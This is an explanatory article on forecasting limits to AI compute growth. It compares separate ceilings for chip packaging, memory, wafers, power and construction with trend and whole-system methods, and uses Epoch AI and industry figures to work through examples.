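# Forecasting the limits on AI compute: separate estimates of chips, power and construction compared with whole-system methods

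## What is being forecast, and three ways to forecast it

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Companies install hundreds of thousands of specialised processors to supply it, in data centres that draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

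Forecasts of AI compute estimate how long its growth can last and what will slow it. They matter because larger training runs have so far produced better models, so a shortage of chips or electricity could slow the whole field. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030 because of bottlenecks in data or energy, but that continued or faster progress is also plausible. Many forecasters estimate the limits from chip output, electricity and construction separately and take the lowest as the overall limit. Others extend the past trend in total compute, and a third group models the whole industry, including prices and investment. It is an open question whether the separate estimates correctly identify the input that limits growth.

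### The supply chain

An AI chip starts as a design from a company such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, nearly all of these firms send their designs to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan; Huawei relies on a separate supply chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields multiple processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

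Other factories, run by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and are the chip's most expensive component. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory stacks into one working chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the main one Nvidia uses.

A finished chip still needs a server with ordinary processors, networking and storage, and the server needs a building with cooling and power equipment. A count of chips includes none of this. Epoch AI put 2025 spending on chip components at roughly $53 billion across four designers, which excludes the rest of the data center, from network switches to land. Building times vary widely. xAI finished its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

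The last links are the grid connection and the power plant, where lead times (the time between ordering an input and being able to use it) can be even longer. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) gives up to two years for a transformer, an average of five years in the queue to connect a new power plant to the US grid, and about ten years for a transmission line. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, so building the plant often takes less time than connecting it.

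### Five quantities that go by the name of compute

A headline about the growth of "AI compute" can refer to any of the following, and they do not move together.

| Quantity | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | FLOP (single arithmetic operations) | Total work that one developer's chips do over weeks or months |
| World stock of AI chips | H100-equivalents | Computing speed in existence at a date |
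| Yearly chip sales | H100-equivalents per year | Computing speed that manufacturers add in a year |
| Power capacity | Megawatts or gigawatts (GW) | Peak load that sites can carry at a date |
| Yearly electricity use | Terawatt-hours (TWh) | Energy that sites consume over a year |

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the duration. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster could have done at most 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the actual figure as 4×10²⁵ FLOP, about 40% of that maximum. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

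Even if the world's stock of AI chips doesn't grow, a developer can make its next training run larger by training for longer or using a bigger share of the stock. OpenAI's share rose in 2025, when its computing power grew about fourfold and the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI still held only 10% to 15% of the operating total at the end of that year. Training runs can therefore grow faster than the stock for some years, but not indefinitely.

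A common unit is needed to measure the stock because chips differ so much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number sold. On this measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the roughly 800,000 Google processors Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 come to 2 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chip specifications, and real performance can differ from them. The sales estimates are also rough, with most of the 90% intervals spanning a factor of about two.

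By the end of 2025 the big designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. (They had also sold about 20 million physical chips, a coincidence of the product mix.) Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Two forecasters can therefore start from estimates of current compute that differ by 40%.

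Chip sales add to the stock of computing power. A tripling of the stock to 20 million H100-equivalents implies that about 13 million were added in 2025. If sales then stopped growing, the stock would still gain about 13 million a year until old chips were retired in large numbers, so a stall in sales growth would not mean that total compute had stopped growing.

Power figures can be misread in two further ways. The first is to mistake the rated power of the chips for the demand of the whole site. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its peak demand is about 1,700 watts with its share of servers, networking and cooling. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI doubles the rating of the chips to get the load of the site, so 10 GW of chips needs roughly 20 GW of data centre. The second is to confuse average consumption with capacity. Goldman Sachs projected that US data centres of all kinds would use 400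 TWh in 2030. One gigawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, so that is an average draw of about 46 GW. But estimates collected by Epoch AI suggest that data centres use only around 40% to 60% of their rated capacity on average, so a draw of 46 GW implies roughly 75 to 115 GW of capacity. A reader who compared the 46 GW with a forecast of rated capacity would be wrong by a factor of about two.

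### Ceilings and predictions

A ceiling is the most computing that one input would allow if every other input were plentiful. Even a correct ceiling can therefore be a very bad prediction of what will happen.

Wafer supply in 2024 shows how far a limit on one input can be from actual output. Nvidia was on course to sell up to 2 million H100s that year, and Epoch AI calculated that these would use about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant manufacturing process. TSMC therefore had enough wafer capacity for about 40 million. Epoch AI's later sales data put the 2024 total for the H100 and the closely related H200 at about 2.7 million. Sales stayed below the wafer limit, but using that limit as a forecast would have overestimated them by a factor of about fifteen. Phone makers wanted the same wafers, and there was far too little packaging and memory to turn 40 million dies into chips.

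Taking the lowest of several ceilings helps, but the result is still only an upper limit, because companies may choose to buy less than they could. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast covered what was technically feasible, without a thorough analysis of whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars involved. Ceilings are also hard to check afterwards, because an outcome below a ceiling does not refute it. A forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by setting ceilings too high to be useful.

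The opposite fault is probably more common. Many published "ceilings" come from suppliers' expansion plans, which are based on the demand suppliers expect, so these ceilings are already partly predictions. For electricity, Epoch AI assumed that supply would not exceed what utilities and independent analysts had forecast, and described the assumption as conservative. If buyers offer more money than the utilities expected, actual supply can exceed those forecasts.

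### The binding constraint

Suppose that by a certain date manufacturers can deliver chips for 10 GW of data centres, builders can finish halls for 8 GW, and utilities can supply 6 GW of power. Then 6 GW will run:

min(10, 8, 6) = 6

Power is the binding constraint, meaning that more of it would raise output now. Another gigawatt of chips would only add to the 4 GW in warehouses, whereas another gigawatt of power would raise the total in service to 7 GW. A second gigawatt of power would raise it to 8 GW, but a third would add nothing because buildings would then be the constraint. If buildings and power both stood at 6 GW, raising output would require more of both. Chip production may have been close to such a tie in 2025, when, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM were both bottlenecks and processor dies were not.

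The minimum rule assumes that the inputs combine in fixed proportions, but those proportions change over a few years. A site that is short of power gains nothing from more chips, but it can increase its computing capacity by switching to more efficient ones. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year, so the same 6 GW can power more H100-equivalents each time the operator replaces the hardware.

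### One question, three methods

Each of the three methods produces its own estimate of how much AI computing will exist at the end of 2030. The arithmetic here is an illustration that uses Epoch AI's data and round numbers. It is not a forecast by Epoch AI.

A bottom-up forecast estimates separately how much computing each component could support, then takes the lowest result. For power, the 2024 forecast put the supply available to AI data centres in the United States by 2030 at about 30 GW. Epoch AI has elsewhere assumed that the country keeps half of the world's AI capacity, which would make 60 GW worldwide. OpenAI's figures give one way to convert this into computing. At the end of 2025, its 1.9 GW supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. If efficiency improved by 40% a year for five years, each would need about 0.2 kilowatts, and 60 GW would support some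 290 million H100-equivalents. The forecaster makes similar estimates for wafers, packaging, memory and buildings.

Each step of the method is explicit, so it is easy to see where it might fail. By the same conversion, the chips sold up to the end of 2025 already needed about 22 GW, so a rise to 60 GW would be less than a tripling in five years. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025 alone. Either growth is about to slow sharply or the power estimate is too low, and we cannot tell which from the calculation alone.

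A top-down forecast extends the history of the total without modeling the parts. One such forecast starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 13 million of them added that year. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock reaches about 2 billion by the end of 2030, seven times the bottom-up figure. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. It falls to about 850 million if additions double each year and rises to nearly 5 billion if they triple. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, so the data do not narrow this range much. The method also does not show where the electricity would come from. At 0.2 kilowatts each, 2 billion H100-equivalents would need more than 400 GW, while the United States generated an average of 477 GW in 2023.

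Published extrapolations often concern a single machine, which is yet another quantity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a dataset of more than 500 systems. Its result, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, is that the leading system in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW if trends continue. Forecasters can also mix the methods. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* starts with the trend and then lists the separate inputs as reasons it might break. Energy economists also use the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down", but for models of individual technologies and models of the whole economy, respectively.

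A system-level forecast lets demand, prices, investment and the supply of each input affect one another. Here the forecaster has to work out how much companies will spend, since spending drives the orders for everything else. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, while chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If spending kept growing at 70% to 2030, the stock would reach about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents, and the yearly bill would pass $8 trillion, or around 8% of the world's present output. If spending grew by 70% in 2026 and then stayed flat, the stock would reach about 290 million. (That this matches the power calculation is an accident of the assumptions.)

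A system-level model has to account for which of these paths the industry takes. Developers with more revenue can buy more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed several large contracts for computing soon afterwards. Scarcity then raises prices, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the early months of the year. Higher prices push out the buyers who value computing least and give suppliers a reason to expand, but new supply arrives only after the lead time of the slowest input, when demand may have changed. Available funding also limits growth in compute. Epoch AI argues that if the leading developers come to use most of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth would require investment to more than double every year from $1 trillion in 2027, and that this would be feasible only if AI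 greatly sped up economic growth.

Of the three methods, only this one can represent a shortage that corrects itself, or a boom that runs out of customers while chips and power are still plentiful. It is also the hardest to do well, because every link needs a number, such as how much packaging output rises when the price of chips rises by 10%, and the AI boom has so far produced only three or four years of data for estimating these numbers.

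## Estimating how many AI chips can be made

A bottom-up forecast of chip output needs a ceiling for each component. For packaging, the calculation is:

chips per year = packaging wafers per year × packages per wafer × packaging yield

2025 is a convenient example because estimates exist for packaging, memory and logic wafers. Suppose all of the world's capacity for these had gone into Nvidia's H200 that year. The H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent.

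### Packaging

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so forecasters rely on analysts' figures for the end of each year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component data uses 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes capacity grew linearly between the two dates and adds up the monthly figures. The midpoints give an average of about 54,000 wafers a month, or 645,000 in the year. Because capacity nearly doubled during the year, multiplying the year-end rate by twelve would give 840,000, which is 30% too many.

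The number of packages on a wafer depends on their size. Epoch AI lays out the dies and memory stacks of each chip on paper and counts how many such rectangles fit on a 300 mm disc. Its totals allow a rough check. It estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the sales table published by Epoch AI shows about 3.8 million Nvidia chips sold that year, or between 20 and 21 per wafer. Between 95% and 99% of packages of this type survive the process, so the figure before losses is about 21. It is probably too low, because some of the 2024 wafers went into chips that Nvidia sold in 2025 or could not sell at all. With a yield of 97%, the packaging ceiling is:

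645,000 × 21 × 0.97 ≈ 13 million H200s

For any other chip, a further step converts packages into computing speed, and this can change the estimate considerably. The same tables imply that each wafer yielded about 43 of Google's smaller processors in 2024. That year's 2.2 million Google chips had the combined speed of only 730,000 H100s, so a wafer of them supplied about 14 H100-equivalents, compared with 20 for a wafer of H200s. A quarter of the chips Nvidia sold that year were H20s, which were slowed down to comply with US export rules for China, and they accounted for no more than about 5% of the computing speed it sold.

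### Memory and logic wafers

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars because memory makers disclose revenue more readily than volume. It estimates the world total by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, then checks the result against annual figures from Micron, which put the market at $35 billion in 2025. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data gives a usual price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At $15, the memory for one chip costs $2,115, or about $2,180 after allowing for stacks lost in failed packages. The 2025 market could therefore have supplied enough memory for about 16 million H200s.

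For logic wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up by assuming that TSMC has 90% of world capacity. In the last quarter of 2025, for instance, $8 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer comes to 400,000 wafers at TSMC and 445,000 worldwide. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put the TSMC figure at 385,000. The H200 uses the older 5 nm family of processes, which accounted for about 2.4 million wafers in the year. Each wafer yields roughly 28 good H200-sized dies.

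| Component | World supply in 2025 | Needed per H200 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 645,000 wafers | 1/20 of a wafer | 13 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | $2,180 | 16 million |
| Logic, 5 nm family | 2.4 million wafers | 1/27 of a wafer | 65 million |

The lowest figure is 13 million, so on these inputs packaging sets the limit. But modest changes to the inputs could alter the ranking of packaging and memory. If a wafer held 25 good packages instead of 20, the two would tie at 16 million, and the memory ceiling varies from 12 million to 24 million across the range of memory prices. Only the ranking of logic wafers is secure, because their ceiling is four or five times higher and no plausible error in the inputs would close that gap. The industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, but the match is partly luck, because companies built a mix of chips, many of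 them faster than an H200.

A change of chip can also change whether memory or packaging is the tighter limit. Nvidia's B300, which took over from the H200, carries 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same price per gigabyte and a 95% yield, $35 billion of memory is enough for 7.7 million B300s. Packaging would be the tighter limit only if a wafer produced fewer than about 12 good B300s. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025, with the B300 in full production, the four largest US chip designers were taking 97% of the world's HBM and 84% of CoWoS capacity. This suggests that memory had become the tighter limit.

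### From a year's output to a stock

The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start, plus output, minus the chips that owners retire. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retirements, and so far this has made little difference. The chips in its table for 2022 add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the stock of 20 million would have been less than 2% smaller.

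Retiring old chips affects the total stock much more once growth slows. If yearly additions grow by a factor of g each year, the share of the stock that is more than three years old is roughly 1/g³. This is 6% at the recent growth factor of 2.5, and 15% at 1.9. If sales were flat, the stock would stop growing after three years with a three-year chip life, and would end up twice as large with a six-year life. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is between three and six years, so a forecast that assumes a plateau is uncertain by a factor of two, while a forecast that assumes rapid growth can ignore the difference.

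### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

In August 2024 Epoch AI used this approach to estimate how many chips could serve a single large training run in 2030. It assumed that production of processor dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Several industry forecasts fell within that range. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year in revenue, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% in volume because prices were rising. Epoch AI similarly adjusted AMD's forecast from 70% to 60%. Shilov (2024) reported that TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected HBM volume to rise 45% a year.

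Chip speed was projected to grow by 44% a year, which doubles it over the two years between chip generations. Multiplied by the growth in the number of chips made, this means yearly output, measured in H100-equivalents, would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

The supply of logic wafers also limited the estimate. Epoch AI projected that the world would make 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030 and that about a fifth would go to data-centre processors. At 28 dies per wafer, that fifth would yield 56 to 207 million dies the size of an H100's, not counting any gain in chip speed. Epoch AI then assumed that one developer would own between 10% and 40% of the stock and would use about 80% of its share for training.

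The median estimate for the largest run was 100 million H100-equivalents, with an 80% interval from 20 million to 400 million. Epoch AI's best guess was that such a run could use about 26% of all chips, so the median implies a world stock of nearly 400 million. Most of the interval's width comes from the assumed annual growth rate. Over six years, growth of 100% a year gives a result 13 times as large as growth of 30%, and the top of the interval is 20 times the bottom.

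Epoch AI named packaging and memory as the main constraints because AI companies could not take large amounts of either from other buyers. Wafers were plentiful by comparison, and Nvidia earned enough on each chip to outbid phone makers for them. One customer had already dominated a process in 2023, when Apple took around 90% of TSMC's 3 nm production. But new packaging plants needed complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff, and memory makers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026. As an upper bound, Epoch AI also considered a case where TSMC devoted all its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI processors. This raised the available computing about tenfold, assuming there would be enough packaging and memory to use the dies.

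A weakness of the 2024 calculation is that it multiplies growth in chip production by growth in chip speed. Epoch AI pointed out that more packaging capacity means more dies of a fixed size, but not necessarily more chips, since newer designs put two dies in one package. If a chip is faster because it contains twice the silicon, it also takes up more packaging, so a forecaster who counts both gains in full will overestimate total computing power. The same problem applies to memory, because a B300 has 3.6 times as much as an H100, and a fixed supply of HBM is therefore enough for far fewer B300s. It is safer to project computing speed per packaging wafer and per gigabyte of memory.

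### Working back from revenue

Another method starts from chip makers' sales. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from computing products, splits it between chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. Its figures imply about $126 billion of revenue from the H100 and H200 outside China through October 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 4 million chips.

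Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the generation before Blackwell and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These are good results for a method that depends on press reports of prices, but the comparison for the older generation is not a fully independent check. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that fixing a programming error pushed the estimate above Nvidia's figure, and that Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, leaving the total almost unchanged.

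Estimating the number of Google's chips requires more assumptions, because Google does not publish how many it buys. Broadcom, which supplies them, forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for one quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking equipment and attributed 85% of the rest to Google, which left about $5.5 billion. It then converted the revenue to calendar quarters and divided by estimated prices, which gave 441,000 chips for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

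Sales figures leave out unsold chips. US restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could not sell, and Reuters reported that Nvidia held another 700,000 H200s at the end of the year. Making all of these chips used packaging and memory. The data also omit the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. More importantly for forecasting, past sales do not show how many more chips the factories could have produced or how fast the factories can expand.

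Capacity figures describe what plants could make, but a plant may stand partly idle or make a design that customers don't want. Epoch AI attributes about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 to the four largest US designers. The rest is some mixture of smaller customers, unused capacity and error.

Comparing estimates based on sales with estimates of supply catches some mistakes. Epoch AI calculates the wafers and memory that chip sales must have required, dates them eight to ten weeks earlier to allow for manufacturing time, and compares them with supply. For the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' estimated use of CoWoS packaging is 99% of capacity. In many of the simulation runs it exceeds 100%, which is impossible, so some inputs in those runs must be wrong. Outside estimates agree well with Epoch AI's for Nvidia but less well for Google. JP Morgan's 2024 figure for Nvidia was 192,000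 wafers, against Epoch AI's 187,000, while its figure for Google was 70,000, against Epoch AI's 51,000.

### How firm the capacity figures are

Forecasts of packaging capacity depend heavily on expansion plans, which change often. In late 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, while the technology site TechSpot reported that capacity could reach 140,000 to 150,000. Plans can also slip. Wccftech reported a target of 90,000 for the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later used a figure of 65,000 to 75,000.

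The most recent figures are in the upper half of the old range. In June 2026, TrendForce (2026) cited investors' estimates that TSMC would process 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with the gap between supply and demand narrowing from about 20% to 10% by December. Epoch AI's table still lists 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. An April report from TrendForce gave about 1.3 million units for all of 2026, possibly rising to 2 million in 2027. If the units are wafers, as the monthly figures suggest, packaging output is doubling in 2026 and could supply about 26 million H200-sized packages.

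The latest memory figures are older and less direct. Epoch AI puts HBM sales at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $45 billion, compared with $7.5 billion in the same quarter of 2024. Sales are a poor guide to physical output because higher prices can raise them even if factories make no more memory. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, May 2026) described all three suppliers as effectively sold out and forecast that the shortage would last through 2027.

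HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and manufacturers can switch production between ordinary DRAM and HBM. In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, much of the growth in HBM production expected that year came from such switching. The ceiling therefore depends partly on how much ordinary DRAM manufacturers are willing to give up, which a count of existing HBM production lines leaves out.

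The calculation treats logic and memory as separate components, but makers of both use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost more than $150 million each. The most advanced logic processes need these machines, and customers have reportedly offered to buy them for the memory maker SK Hynix. If logic and memory plants both plan to expand with machines from ASML's limited supply, a forecaster cannot assume that both plans will be met. CoWoS packaging does not need EUV machines, which is one reason packaging capacity is cheaper to add.

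Wafer supply matters more as AI chips move to newer processes. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm wafers. According to Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%*, TSMC is raising its 3 nm output from around 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or roughly 2 million a year. At 28 dies per wafer, filling 26 million packages with one die each would take about 930,000 wafers. If all AI chips used 3 nm, they would need nearly half of the supply, whereas the four designers used about 10% of combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity in 2025. The real share is lower because many chips made in 2026 still use the older process. But TrendForce reports that 3 nm capacity already falls short of demand, so a forecaster can no longer leave wafers out of the comparison.

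Adding up suppliers' figures can also count the same chips twice. JP Morgan lists Google's packaging under Broadcom, so a total that included both companies would be too high. Packaging plants may be double-counted too. TrendForce's June report adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at outside packaging firms to TSMC's own capacity, for an industry total near 200,000. That total is correct only if the outside firms carry out the whole process. If they finish wafers that TSMC has begun, the total could be closer to 130,000, about a third lower.

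## Estimating how much power and construction will be ready

To find how much AI compute the electricity supply can support, a forecaster converts computing into the megawatts it requires and then estimates how many megawatts utilities and builders can have ready by a given date.

### From a training run to gigawatts

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 MW at 1,700 watts each. If the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, one in 2030 would take 2×10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much computing. Its power need would grow by far less:

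27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The factor of 4 is the gain in chips' energy efficiency by 2030, at 28% a year. The 2 reflects a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which takes about half the energy per operation. The 3 allows for longer training runs, since their length had been growing by 20% a year.

A longer run uses the same energy at a lower rate, so a developer can reduce the power it needs by training for longer. Finishing the 2030 run in Llama's 72 days would take about 17 GW. There is less room to lengthen the run, because Epoch AI doubts that developers will let one last more than a year while better training methods appear.

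The efficiency figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI now estimates that the efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, which compounds to a factor of 7.5 over six years and would cut the power requirement to about 3 GW. That factor may be too high, because if part of the faster improvement comes from 8-bit arithmetic, the calculation counts it twice.

### The supply left for AI

Epoch AI estimated the power supply from average US data-centre consumption of just over 20 GW, which corresponds to about 40 GW of rated capacity. At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would grow 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times what it had at the end of 2023. If a single training run could use 26% of that, the same share Epoch AI assumed for chips, it would have about 8 GW, enough for the 6 GW run.

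The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to both. Epoch AI considered total growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. With other uses fixed at 60 GW, that range gives:

| Yearly growth of US data-centre capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 70 GW | about 10 GW |
| 15% | about 90 GW | about 30 GW |
| 20% | about 120 GW | about 60 GW |
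| 30% | about 190 GW | about 130 GW |

North American capacity had grown by about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and operators were planning growth of 32% a year for 2024 and 2025. Extending the 20% rate would have doubled the estimate for AI.

The starting figure may also be too low. Epoch AI checked its 40 GW against a SemiAnalysis count of 36 GW for North America at the end of 2023, but that count covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI itself notes that cooling and power losses raise the total by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. That gives 43 to 54 GW.

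The estimate also assumes that AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave. AI would get 53 GW if other uses stayed at 37 GW, but about 21 GW if they grew by 11% a year, the top of the forecast range. Epoch AI acknowledged that data-centre owners could give AI more of their capacity if AI proved more profitable.

New halls are easier to divert to AI than old ones. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips draws 190 to 230 kilowatts. A hall built for ordinary servers may be unable to power or cool such a rack, so AI could more plausibly take the 23 GW of expected growth in other uses than the 37 GW already in place. The 30 GW is what AI would get if owners kept to existing plans, so a strict ceiling would be higher.

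A national total can also overstate how much power is usable, because spare power in one state can't run chips in another. Epoch AI expected single campuses to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so an 8 GW run would have to be spread over several sites. It judged that network links between the sites would probably not be the obstacle. The local grid might be, however. Mughees and colleagues point out that a region with plenty of electricity may have little to spare where a large campus would connect, because of limits on its lines and transformers.

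### Demand forecasts used as supply limits

Epoch AI took its 15% growth rate largely from utilities and analysts. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, was planning for data-centre power to grow 10% to 15% a year, and Goldman Sachs projected 15% for the country. These are mainly forecasts of demand. Utilities prepare for the growth they expect, so a forecaster who treats a utility's plan as a limit on supply, and concludes that AI must slow down, may only be repeating what the utility assumed about AI. Epoch AI called its estimate conservative for this reason.

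A demand forecast can increase planned power supply even when the forecast is disputed. In December 2025 Georgia's regulator authorised Georgia Power to procure and build 9,885 MW of new generating capacity, according to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves Georgia Power's major generation expansion*. The regulator's own staff had warned that much of the request rested on speculative demand.

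Published outlooks can change quickly for the same reason. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plots three forecasts of US data-centre capacity through 2030, which McKinsey published in March, September and December 2024 and revised upwards over that time. The physical limits on construction can't have changed much in nine months, so the revisions probably reflect new views of demand.

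Utility forecasts can also overpredict demand. St. John points out in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem* that utilities in most of the United States earn guaranteed profits on the money they spend on plants and lines, and many of them over-forecast demand in the past decade. The same forecast can therefore understate the limit on what is possible while overstating what customers will use.

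A ceiling that doesn't depend on expected demand would have to be based on how much the power industry can physically build. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. Data-centre growth from 40 to 90 GW needs only about 8 GW a year. Cost isn't prohibitive either, though construction time is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that new gas plants, even with carbon capture, would add about 20% to the cost of H100s and about 40% to the cost of the chips available in 2030.

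### Lead times

According to Xie and colleagues, new generation and transmission typically take 3 to 7 years to complete, much longer than a data centre. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) gives times for several of the steps.

| Step | Time from order or application | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years | Xie and colleagues |
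| Solar plant with batteries | 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Transformer | Up to 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Gas turbine | 3 years at the fastest; waiting lists of 4 to 7 | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | Epoch AI |

A forecaster can't simply add these times together, because builders work on several steps at once. Take the gas plant that Newkirk and colleagues model. It needs 40 months of construction, and the turbine arrives 36 months after the order. They assume that 30% of the construction, or 12 months, has to wait for the turbine, while the other 28 months of work go on in the meantime:

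time to opening = max(36, 28) + 12 = 48 months

The early work finishes eight months before the turbine arrives, so hiring more builders for it would not make the opening any earlier. If the turbine arrived in 28 months, the opening would move up to month 40. Even faster delivery would help only if the builders also sped up.

The same reasoning applies to a whole site. Suppose a developer orders everything in January 2027, and that the building takes 18 months, the transformers 24 and the grid connection 48. The site opens in January 2031, after the building has stood empty for two and a half years. Finishing the building six months sooner would only leave it empty for longer. If the developer instead powers the site from its own solar plant, ready in 24 months, the site opens in January 2029. The transformers also take 24 months, so they then limit the opening date as much as the solar plant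 does.

Schedules built from typical times tend to be too optimistic, because a delay to any critical step delays the opening. If three parallel steps each have an 80% chance of finishing by the planned date, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three finish by then is 51%.

Labour affects how many steps can run in parallel. If the same electricians have to fit out both the hall and the substation, one job has to wait. In a regional boom, developers compete for the same crews, and a forecaster who schedules each project separately will miss the resulting delays. Data centres also typically take several years after connection to reach full load, according to *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the consultancy E3.

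### Counting the project pipeline

To forecast the next few years, a forecaster can count individual projects instead of applying a growth rate. Utilities list the customers that have asked for power, but these requests add up to much more than the demand that will appear. Jonathan Koomey, a specialist in the energy use of computing, told St. John that a developer may approach five or more utilities about a single data centre.

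Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of building a single 1 GW data centre and applies to five utilities, each equally likely to get it. The utilities' lists of requests together show 5 GW. If each utility gives the project a 60% chance, their forecasts add up to 3 GW. Each should give it 12%, which makes the expected total 0.6 GW. Utilities don't share these enquiries, so they can't easily find the duplicates, although comparing the total with the world's chip output can expose some of the excess.

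Lists of proposed power plants also overstate future supply. At the end of 2025, according to Mughees and colleagues, 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were waiting to connect to the US grid. Xie and colleagues write that historically fewer than a quarter of queued generation projects have reached commercial operation. A forecaster who counted the whole queue as future supply would predict no shortage.

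The usual correction is to weight each project:

expected load = requested load × chance of opening × share of the request that the customer uses

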